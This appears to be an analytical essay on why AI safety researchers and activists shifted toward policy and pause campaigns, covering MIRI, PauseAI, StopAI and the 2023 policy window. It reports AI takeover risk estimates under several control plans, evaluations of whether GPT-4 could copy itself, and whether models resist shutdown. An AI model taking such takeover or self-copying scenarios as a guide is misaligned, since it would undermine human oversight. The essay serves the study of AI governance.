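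Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to the LessWrong copy of *Ways to buy time* and described asking at least 19 people in the field to argue for working on AI alignment. Only two gave an argument that Shah did not consider clearly flawed. Many could not explain why alignment still needed work when InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, already seemed to do what its users wanted. Shah concluded that large-scale outreach would mostly spread false beliefs in the hope that they would slow AI down. Shah thought the useful items on the list, such as safety standards, were better left to people who joined the companies' safety teams and knew what was feasible there.

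The test was small and demanding, with one expert as examiner. JanB, another commenter, pointed out that researchers can do good technical work without learning to make the whole case, and expected to learn it in only one to three months. A legislator may also need a less complete argument than Shah did. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an average researcher could start persuading people immediately.

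### Grace's case that a slowdown is possible

Katja Grace's essay appeared the following month and addressed a premise that Larsen and colleagues had mostly taken for granted, that AI can be slowed down. Grace argued that people often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering, because they worry about safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have avoided genetically modifying people even though they have no explicit agreement to do so, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases show that a technology's economic value does not guarantee that people will pursue it. They are weaker evidence that AI can be slowed down, because rich companies are racing to develop AI, which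 was not true of human cloning.

Grace also questioned whether rival countries and companies really have to race, using a simple game. Each side can build AI, at a cost of one unit, or hold off. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything they have, which is ten units each. If they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's ten units. The average result for one side is then:

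| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold off** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Neither side gains by holding off while its rival builds AI, or by building it while its rival holds off. Talks could therefore move them from a race to a lasting halt. Talks could not do this in an ordinary arms race, because each side would do better by building regardless of what the other did.

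The outcome depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. With the other numbers unchanged, a side should always build if it puts the chance of destruction below 45%, and never build if it puts the chance above 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented and that extinction would be far worse than the game implies. If each side stood to lose 100 units from destruction instead of ten, holding off would make sense once the chance passed about 8%, so long as the rival held off too. Pessimism about alignment is therefore a reason to want a delay, and campaigners may also have to spread it among governments and executives to get one.

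Grace thought people could be convinced that AI is dangerous. In a survey, the median machine learning researcher had given a 5 to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and strangers such as taxi drivers had seemed receptive when Grace raised the subject. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, but admitted having little evidence for this. The strangers' reactions are weak evidence of how those leaders would respond, because the leaders have companies to lose.

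Grace thought even a short delay would be worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had warned that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that public opinion can change a great deal in a year, as it had within weeks in February 2020, so a one-year delay might lead to several more years. Relations between countries might also improve. These gains don't depend on progress in alignment, so they partly answer the worry that extra time would not help alignment researchers. Shah, however, saw a risk in waiting, because computing power would continue to improve, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI built later to take over.

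Habryka and Grace both expected regulators to understand advanced AI poorly. Habryka feared that clumsy rules would make AI less safe, while Grace thought they would still slow the industry, as badly designed regulation usually does. Grace tentatively concluded that people should probably try to slow AI, and should at least think about it. A reader of an early draft later recalled a fairly large change in strategy around the time Grace's essay came out, with slowing AI becoming a much more common goal.

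### When the companies are the problem

Clumsy rules are much less useful to an adoption pessimist, who wants companies to apply particular safety measures. Larsen and colleagues were mainly alignment pessimists. Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was Alexander's, that a slowdown could put less careful companies in the lead. The three replied that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment. They would therefore accept a lower chance that companies would implement a solution in return for a better chance of finding one, a trade that an adoption pessimist would refuse.

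They also had little faith in the companies. For each of several proposed safety measures, they put the chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use it at about 20% if either built AGI within a few years. But they treated making companies more willing to use such measures as a side benefit of buying time. TW123, a commenter who had discussed similar ideas with Dan Hendrycks, thought it should be a main aim, since coordination between companies could decide whether they adopted any alignment proposal.

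Doubt that companies will adopt safeguards is a reason to work on governance even if alignment turns out to be easy. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, Effective Altruism Forum user sammyboiz argued that a company may ignore a safeguard found by an independent researcher because using it would take time and effort. Sammyboiz also argued for a pause, partly because alignment research often makes AI more capable. One commenter replied that alignment looked easier than people had expected in 2015, since language models by then generally followed instructions and did not resist being shut down. The commenter still saw a need for governance, but thought that if alignment is easy, governments should concentrate on misuse and on the danger that AI makes a catastrophic war more likely, whereas if it is hard, they most need a way to delay AI.

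Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, used to think that misaligned AI was a very hard problem that might need deep new insights. Five years later, Shlegeris could list about 40 measures, none especially difficult, that would probably remove most of the problem, but had become much more doubtful that AI companies would have the time or willingness to adopt them. Someone who asked only how hard alignment is would hear growing optimism and miss this strong reason to work on regulation.

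Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, quoted this remark in a 2026 essay arguing that political will, not research, is the current bottleneck. He also cited ratings of the companies' safety practices by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would score 59%. The 24-point gap is good evidence that companies leave useful measures unused, since at least one competitor already uses each of them. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because they may include measures that nobody has worked out how to implement.

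Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and is therefore pessimistic on both counts. Segerie argues that more political will would make companies apply existing techniques and allow more time for the remaining research. The essay mainly asks people in governance to do less research and more persuasion, with at least as many advocates as researchers and perhaps three times as many. Segerie wants them to concentrate on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how seriously governments take the risk. The essay does not call for abandoning alignment research. Segerie does advocacy for a living and told readers to discount the argument accordingly.

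Some of Segerie's own evidence suggests how hard that would be. In one study of doorstep persuasion, ten-minute conversations using one of the best methods known moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, and concludes that officials have to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. If so, each result will take many advocates a long time. Segerie thinks they cannot just wait for an alarming incident, because an incident changes policy only if officials already understand what it means.

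In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to quantify the value of political will by estimating the risk of an AI takeover at five levels of effort. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, the risk is 7%. Under Plan D, which Segerie considers close to the present situation, about ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures with limited resources, and the risk is about 45%. Under Plan E, almost nobody tries, and the risk is 75%. By these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84%.

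Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. In July 2026 Greenblatt, Larsen and four others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For this scenario, Greenblatt estimates that Plan A would leave a takeover risk of about 19%, even with both governments cooperating on a ten-year delay. That is 58% lower than the risk of about 45% under Plan D.

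Both sets of figures estimate what political will would achieve, but not how likely advocates are to create it. If a campaign shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would lower the overall risk by about a quarter of a percentage point on the revised numbers. The estimates also do not separate the benefit of extra time from the benefit of making companies use known measures, so people who are pessimistic about alignment and people who are pessimistic about companies adopting those measures could both cite them.

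After weighing how likely each level of effort was, Greenblatt recommended that safety researchers work mainly on Plan D and the slightly better-supported Plan C, rather than mostly become campaigners. Both plans depend heavily on staff and leaders inside the AI companies. The numbers help explain this choice. If the 2025 figure for Plan E still holds, having about ten committed people at each company instead of almost none lowers the risk by 30 points. Moving from that to an international agreement lowers it by another 26, but a few dozen hires are much easier to arrange than a treaty between the United States and China.

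## Who moved into policy and pause campaigns, and the reasons they gave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023, after about twenty years of work on alignment. Greenblatt advises most safety researchers against such a move. MIRI's leaders explained the shift in writing at nearly every stage, so the order of events is unusually clear.

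### MIRI gives up on its research plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in a short history of the organisation that Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and that the group turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mainly built communities of people who would take extinction risks seriously, which gave them early experience of outreach. In 2013 they began to concentrate on theory, such as what it means for a machine to have goals and make decisions.

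In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious programme, most of which it kept secret. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting billions of numbers a little at a time until the network performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI's researchers hoped to find another way to build powerful AI that people could align. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the problem because Soares thought the field had a deadline. MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the methods that other groups favoured.

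MIRI was pessimistic about alignment nearly two years before ChatGPT, but this did not lead it into politics. The three possible plans it listed were to house a wider range of research, to commit to an entirely new approach, or to carry the old theories forward in another form. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the failed work, and others explored new ideas. Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, so it was not short of money.

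Yudkowsky became even more pessimistic. Late in 2021 he wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and on 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but most of the post was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed and advised people to work on raising its odds of survival, however small those odds were. He warned them against desperate schemes that could succeed only if some convenient assumption were true. He also said he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

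The post contained no political programme. Yudkowsky told readers not to run through the streets wailing of doom, because that would associate the truth with people who could not control themselves. But he argued for talking openly about the danger, since years of trying not to alarm anyone had achieved nothing. MIRI later based its campaign on the same idea.

Two readers reacted differently to the post's extreme pessimism, but neither took it as a reason to lobby. One wrote that the post showed that nobody knew what to do and finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. The other replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which accepts for the sake of argument that doom is likely but objects that Yudkowsky's framing is depressing and demotivating.

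### The public response of 2023

Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023. In March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, enforced by an international agreement. A year later, Harlan Stewart recalled in MIRI's newsletter that the article had been the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and had prompted questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI's staff had not expected the public and policymakers to respond so reasonably.

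That October, Soares handed leadership of MIRI to Bourgon, until then the chief operating officer. In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Wider awareness of AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. The change of direction was not yet obvious to outsiders. In November, *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still introduced MIRI to a group of senators as a nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

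Bourgon announced MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. MIRI would continue its research but would probably put policy and communications first.

Bourgon said MIRI changed its mind about an international halt because "our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined" and because "the moderate success of our communications efforts has increased our hope in that direction".

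The dates suggest that the first reason was not enough. MIRI's leaders had given up on their main programme by December 2020 and already thought little of everyone else's. For the next two years they looked for better plans, argued with other researchers and wrote up their views. Bourgon conceded that, despite the lack of technical progress, they had until recently placed much more hope in some technical solution than in a treaty because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. Those obstacles began to look smaller in 2023.

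Doubt about alignment grew in the same year, which makes the two reasons harder to separate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. They made it seem more plausible that companies could build a world-destroying AGI with few further advances, which would leave less time for research. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was nine years until AGI.

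The second reason was probably not enough by itself either. In the comments on the announcement, a MIRI staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

MIRI's later accounts put much more weight on its doubts about alignment research. In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI said that this research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research, and that it had changed its focus for these reasons. The update mentioned the friendlier public mood only later, as a reason donors might find the new strategy easier to support. Someone who read only this account would think MIRI had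 changed its focus just because it had lost faith in alignment research.

Money explains little of the change. MIRI's leaders did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for campaigning. Their first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million of the $6 million they wanted. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had long financed Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million early in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These donations came about three years after the change of direction, so they could not have influenced the decision, though the hope of large donations could have.

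### The dissent, and the people who did the new work

Bourgon printed one colleague's objection in a footnote, signed "Lisa". This was almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's newly hired research manager, whom Bourgon thanked by full name for comments on the post. Thiergart agreed a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength and should remain a substantial part of its work. She wanted more experiments and more technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She thought scientific advisers, regulators and company leaders needed good technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She also doubted campaigners would win much regulation within one to three years, and expected more from persuading the companies.

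By April 2024, Stewart reported, Thiergart and Peter Barnett had become the first members of a technical governance team, which hoped to grow to between five and eight people that year. They planned to look for weaknesses in AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", which are promises to add safeguards as models become more dangerous. They would also advise policymakers and answer consultations from American, European and United Nations bodies. Thiergart could do this work without sharing her colleagues' faith in a public campaign.

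The team's later work focused more on a halt. In their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Aaron Scher compared several ways governments might handle AI. In one, governments regulate it as lightly as they do now, and in another, rival countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher judged that every path except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI applications that are safe.

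Some of the treaty's drafters had moved from alignment research. Barnett had recently argued, in a report with Jeremy Gillen, that without fundamental advances, training powerful AI leads by default to misalignment and catastrophe. According to the MIRI team's staff page, Scher had done alignment research with MATS in the summer of 2023 and then managed four student teams working on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. His alignment career was therefore fairly short and began after politicians had become interested in AI.

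A third drafter, Brian Abeyta, was a new entrant who had been the Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council (Stewart, 2025, *MIRI Newsletter 124*). MIRI also hired many of its communications staff from outside alignment research. Stewart, for example, had taught mathematics and programming and worked at AI Impacts. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) counted about seven people in communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares. A few months later the team had grown from five to thirteen, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*. McAleese's 2025 table gave MIRI five FTEs, which therefore seems too low even for the communications team, without counting the governance researchers.

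Several of the researchers who built MIRI's reputation did not become campaigners. Evan Hubinger, whose alignment work MIRI had showcased in 2020, continued that work at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who had also worked at MIRI, is now at Redwood Research. When MIRI (2024) published its June newsletter, one reader asked how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and its other theorists would now earn a living. Another thought it odd to campaign for more time for research without funding the research. MIRI still supports a little alignment research, but an organisation can change fields while many of its researchers stay in the old one, which is obscured when McAleese moves MIRI to the non-technical table.

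Yudkowsky and Soares changed their work. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers as its main audience and said it aimed to "shatter" the range of ideas that respectable people would discuss. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list but cost much more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI accepted the loss because the book's purpose was to raise an alarm.

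Larsen and colleagues wanted to buy time to give the best alignment researchers a few more years. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt for a different reason. According to Bourgon, they think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first find a way to make people much smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, and then let those people work on alignment. On this view, a two-year pause would achieve very little, and doubling the number of alignment researchers might achieve even less.

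By 2026 MIRI said the only reasonable response was to stop AI development altogether until someone had solved alignment. Most of the publications it listed in early December 2026 were political. Its staff had written memos for policymakers on China's willingness to negotiate and on AI agents that might escape human control. Scher, who had studied interpretability and sycophancy a few years earlier, wrote a statement on the danger of extinction that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

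### Larsen, Conjecture and the government institutes

Thomas Larsen did alignment research at MIRI before helping to write the case for buying time. In 2023 he founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington to lobby Congress for binding safety rules. His doubts about research gave him a reason to leave it, and they clearly came before the political opening of 2023. But his 2022 proposals were aimed at AI companies, so the events of 2023 probably helped turn him towards Congress. He later left lobbying and joined the AI Futures Project.

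Akash Wasil, one of his co-authors, is a less clear case. Wasil had been a doctoral student in psychology and came to AI safety mainly as an organiser and recruiter. He knew the alignment field well but had not made a career of alignment research, so he counts as a new entrant. By his own account, he held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who took over CAIP from Larsen, also counts as a new entrant.

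ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, came out of Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on alignment. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had been in charge of policy at Conjecture, so he stayed in the same field when he changed employer in 2023. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, comes closer to having moved from alignment research into campaigning. He had helped to build openly available language models and then directed alignment research. He became a prominent public opponent of superintelligence while still running the company, so a count of job changes would not include him.

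Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught courses in AI safety before founding CeSIA, and co-wrote with many others a technical paper on the limits of training AI with human feedback. He spent much of his time teaching, but had done enough alignment research to count as someone who moved from research into policy. His reasons combine doubt that alignment research will succeed with doubt that its results will be adopted.

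Technical researchers who joined government institutes mostly kept doing technical work. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped invent a method of overseeing AI systems by having them debate each other, left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in 2024. Moves like these are poor evidence of despair about alignment research, since governments need people who can test AI models even when that research is going well.

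Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He then founded the AI Futures Project. His reason for leaving was at least partly adoption pessimism, but he had worked largely on governance at OpenAI, so his was not a typical case of an alignment researcher giving up.

### The founders of the pause groups

Neither the founder of PauseAI nor its current leader came from alignment research. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in 2023. Maxime Fournes, who leads it now, used to work in quantitative finance.

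In 2026, da Rui and Fournes set out PauseAI's reasoning in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which is mainly about the political pressures that limit what politicians can do. They imagine a policy expert from ControlAI giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament, who believes it but does nothing, because no voters have asked her to act and her own government wants investment from the AI industry. Something similar had happened at their conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

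Fournes also draws on his time in finance, where a fund manager who makes the same bets as everyone else is safe from blame in a bad year. He thinks a similar concern for reputation keeps officials and senior professionals from speaking up about AI, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any view about interpretability.

Doubt about alignment is still part of PauseAI's case. Da Rui and Fournes think that companies either underestimate how hard it is to align a superintelligence or are reckless about it, and that nobody should build one without knowing how to keep it safe. But they describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and would support a better one if they found it. They chose a pause because a movement needs one clear demand.

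Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and has never been an alignment researcher. She spent about a decade as an organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit associated with it. Elmore says she had to leave that job to campaign for a pause. She expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, when an outside regulator has real power over the companies. She accuses people who take safety jobs at AI companies of making the problem worse.

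StopAI broke away from this group. Elmore says she threw its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, out of PauseAI for wanting to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that members block the entrances to OpenAI's offices and intend to plead necessity in court, arguing that they broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have used this defence with mixed results. StopAI hoped that a successful plea would let it keep blocking AI offices and data centres legally. Its members say they want to prevent several imminent harms, including extinction. Reichstadter had previously protested for abortion rights, and neither founder is known for alignment research.

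None of these five people had been doing alignment research, but they may still have acted on pessimism about it. For example, someone could read Yudkowsky, conclude that alignment researchers will fail, and start a protest group. If so, the doubts of a few technical researchers could have had a large effect on governance work, even if very few of those researchers moved into it.

### How many of the named people were movers

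The table lists the main figures whose earlier careers and public arguments are both known. The reasons come from these people or their organisations, and some are general arguments for the work more than explanations of a career change.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role | Date | Stated reason | Alignment research first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Alignment researcher at MIRI | Author and campaigner for a halt | 2023 | Little hope for alignment in time; a receptive public | Yes |
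| Nate Soares | Alignment researcher and head of MIRI | Author and campaigner for a halt | 2023 | Little hope for alignment in time; new political possibilities | Yes |
| Peter Barnett | Alignment researcher at MIRI | Governance researcher at MIRI | 2024 | Without a halt, the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable | Yes |
| Aaron Scher | Alignment researcher with MATS | Governance researcher at MIRI | After 2023 | Without a halt, the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable | Yes |
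| Thomas Larsen | Alignment researcher | Founder of CAIP | 2023 | Delay gives the best researchers more time | Yes |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Teacher and technical researcher | Founder of CeSIA | 2024 | Political will is scarcer than research | Yes, part of the time |
| Akash Wasil | Psychology student, then AI safety organiser | Policy advocate | 2023 | Delay gives the best researchers more time | No |
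| Andrea Miotti | Policy lead at Conjecture | Founder of ControlAI | 2023 | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence | No |
| Joep Meindertsma | Software entrepreneur | Founder of PauseAI | 2023 | AI could soon cause human extinction | No |
| Holly Elmore | Organiser and researcher in effective altruism | Founder of PauseAI US | 2023 | Useful safety work will come only after a pause | No |
| Maxime Fournes | Quantitative finance | Leader of PauseAI | By 2026 | Politicians need public pressure before they act | No |
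| Sam Kirchner | Outside AI research | Co-founder of StopAI | 2024 | To prevent imminent harms, including extinction | No |
| Guido Reichstadter | Abortion-rights protester | Co-founder of StopAI | 2024 | To prevent imminent harms, including extinction | No |

Six of the thirteen had done alignment research, but none of the five people who founded or lead PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI had. Five of those six had worked at MIRI or still do. Colleagues influence each other, and MIRI may have hired people who already shared its leaders' views, so the five cases are not independent evidence about why researchers move into policy and pause campaigns. Hubinger and Shlegeris also came from MIRI but stayed in technical work.

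These thirteen people are not a random sample, so the proportion of movers among them can't be used to estimate the proportion in the whole field. They are mostly founders and authors. Hardly any officials at the European AI Office, for example, have published an essay on why they took the job.

Public statements over-represent people who wanted to explain themselves, and many of those people also wanted something from their readers. MIRI's updates were partly addressed to donors and possible recruits. Da Rui and Fournes were asking for money, and so was Elmore in her account of leaving her old job. Pause campaigners also have reason to publicise researchers who lose hope, since da Rui and Fournes count safety researchers walking out of AI companies as an important signal to the public. Fortune covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 in *Anthropic researcher resigns,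 warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). A researcher who moves to a think tank because the salary is better, or because a grant has ended, has little reason to announce it. Doubt about alignment is therefore probably more common among the published reasons than among the real ones.

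## How political attention opened in 2023 and again in 2026

The dates of career moves are easier to check than the reasons for them. If political opportunity explains the moves, they should have followed official interest. Politicians' interest in AI rose sharply in 2023, fell in some places during 2024 and 2025, and rose again in 2026, which gives two rises to compare with what safety-minded people did.

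The usual account of such openings comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed Washington officials and specialists for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon describes three processes that develop mostly separately. Officials start to see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or another striking event. Specialists work out proposals, which may go unused for years. The political mood changes with elections, public opinion and the demands of interest groups. A policy window opens when a new problem or a new mood lets somebody attach a waiting proposal to it. The window may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, the alarming event fades from memory, different people take office, or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

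An open window therefore mostly helps people who already have a proposal and know whom to take it to. A researcher who has just left an alignment team may have neither. On Kingdon's account, campaigners also have a reason to stay after a window closes, because they will need proposals and contacts for the next one. If officials lose interest, recruitment should slow well before most members leave the advocacy groups.

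### The work that 2023 created

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and millions of people could see what AI could do. Some of the first new work was technical. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let evaluators from the Alignment Research Center test whether the model could gather resources or copy itself without human help. Their team later became METR.

In an open letter published about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading company stopped. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, also wanted governments to create regulators, audits and liability rules, which someone would have to design. The institute published its own recommendations for policymakers in April. The call for a pause also gave protesters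 a simple demand, and Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI around it in May. These efforts needed policy researchers and volunteers, but offered few paid jobs.

On 30 May 2023, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no proposal, so congressional aides who wanted to know what to do next had to ask someone. Akash Wasil was meeting dozens of congressional aides in May and June.

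The Senate also mostly wanted advice. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine discussions called AI Insight Forums. The forums ran from September to December 2023 and called on more than a hundred expert witnesses, but they created few lasting jobs. The witnesses did not all share the field's fears. Malo Bourgon put MIRI's case at the forum on doomsday risks, but the senators also received a statement from Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She traced most predictions of catastrophe to the idea of "God-like AI". The phrase came from the investor Ian Hogarth, who used it in a widely read *Financial Times* article in April 2023.

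Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and made Hogarth its chair in June. Hogarth needed researchers who could test new models, and the civil service had almost none. On 1 and 2 November, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and dozens of academics worked on it part-time.

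Of all these events, the taskforce and the summit created the most lasting jobs, and many of those were technical. The European AI Office was only partly a result of the events of 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and someone would have had to enforce it even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. But legislators greatly expanded the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and people worried about catastrophe most wanted to work on those rules.

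In Kingdon's terms, the field was short of proposals in 2023. Two years earlier, Luke Muehlhauser had found very little agreement about which policies would do more good than harm. Officials who were alarmed but had no agreed remedy set up bodies to find out more. This helped people who could test AI models or explain them to ministers more than it helped those who wanted a treaty.

### Whether new groups followed the attention

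The founding dates of the best-known campaign groups fit the opportunity explanation well. The Center for AI Policy, ControlAI, PauseAI and PauseAI US all started in 2023, and StopAI and CeSIA followed in 2024. But some founders had the idea before ChatGPT. Larsen and colleagues published their case for buying time a few weeks before its release, and Hendrycks's centre, which organised the extinction statement, dates from 2022.

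The appearance of many new governance groups is also weak evidence of a shift towards governance if just as many technical groups appeared at the same time. McAleese's 2025 list allows a rough comparison by the number of people who worked in 2025 at organisations founded after 2022.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| All FTEs on the 2025 list | 620 | 489 |
| At organisations founded after 2022 | about 220 (35%) | 195 (40%) |
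| The same, leaving out government bodies | about 170 of 570 (30%) | 110 of 404 (27%) |

New organisations make up a slightly larger share of the non-technical side than of the technical side, but only because of the government bodies. Outside government, people founded technical groups at least as readily as governance groups, so the excitement over ChatGPT seems to have enlarged the whole field. That excitement better explains why governance grew than why it grew faster than alignment research.

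The comparison rests on McAleese's guesses about size and leaves out growth at older organisations. GovAI, for instance, expanded a great deal between the two counts, and political interest may well be why.

Applications to training programmes would show more precisely when interest rose. Applications have multiplied in recent years, but the programmes do not seem to have published yearly figures back to 2022 that separate governance applicants from technical ones. A rise in applications to MATS after ChatGPT would not help much, because its early cohorts trained for technical research, and it would even count against the idea that newcomers had lost hope in alignment.

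If political opportunity contributed to the shift, some people who were fairly hopeful about alignment would also have moved into government, and at least one prominent researcher did. In April 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, which is frightening but far less pessimistic than MIRI's view that extinction was extremely likely without a halt. A year later he was head of safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

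Others came from outside alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%, and had previously believed that general AI was decades away. Hinton had changed his mind about when dangerous AI would arrive, and he had no career in alignment to leave. Bengio signed the pause letter, testified to the Senate and chaired the international report before starting a new alignment project. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does technical research on safer AI.

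These people are famous and unusually free to choose their work. Nobody has surveyed the institutes' ordinary staff about how hard they think alignment is, so the share of optimists among them is unknown.

### The reversals of 2024 and 2025

The political opening began to narrow in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in the week of the Bletchley summit. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The American and British governments declined to sign the summit's final declaration.

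Within days Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI bill was also delayed, and PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* warned supporters that it might not come into force until at least 2027.

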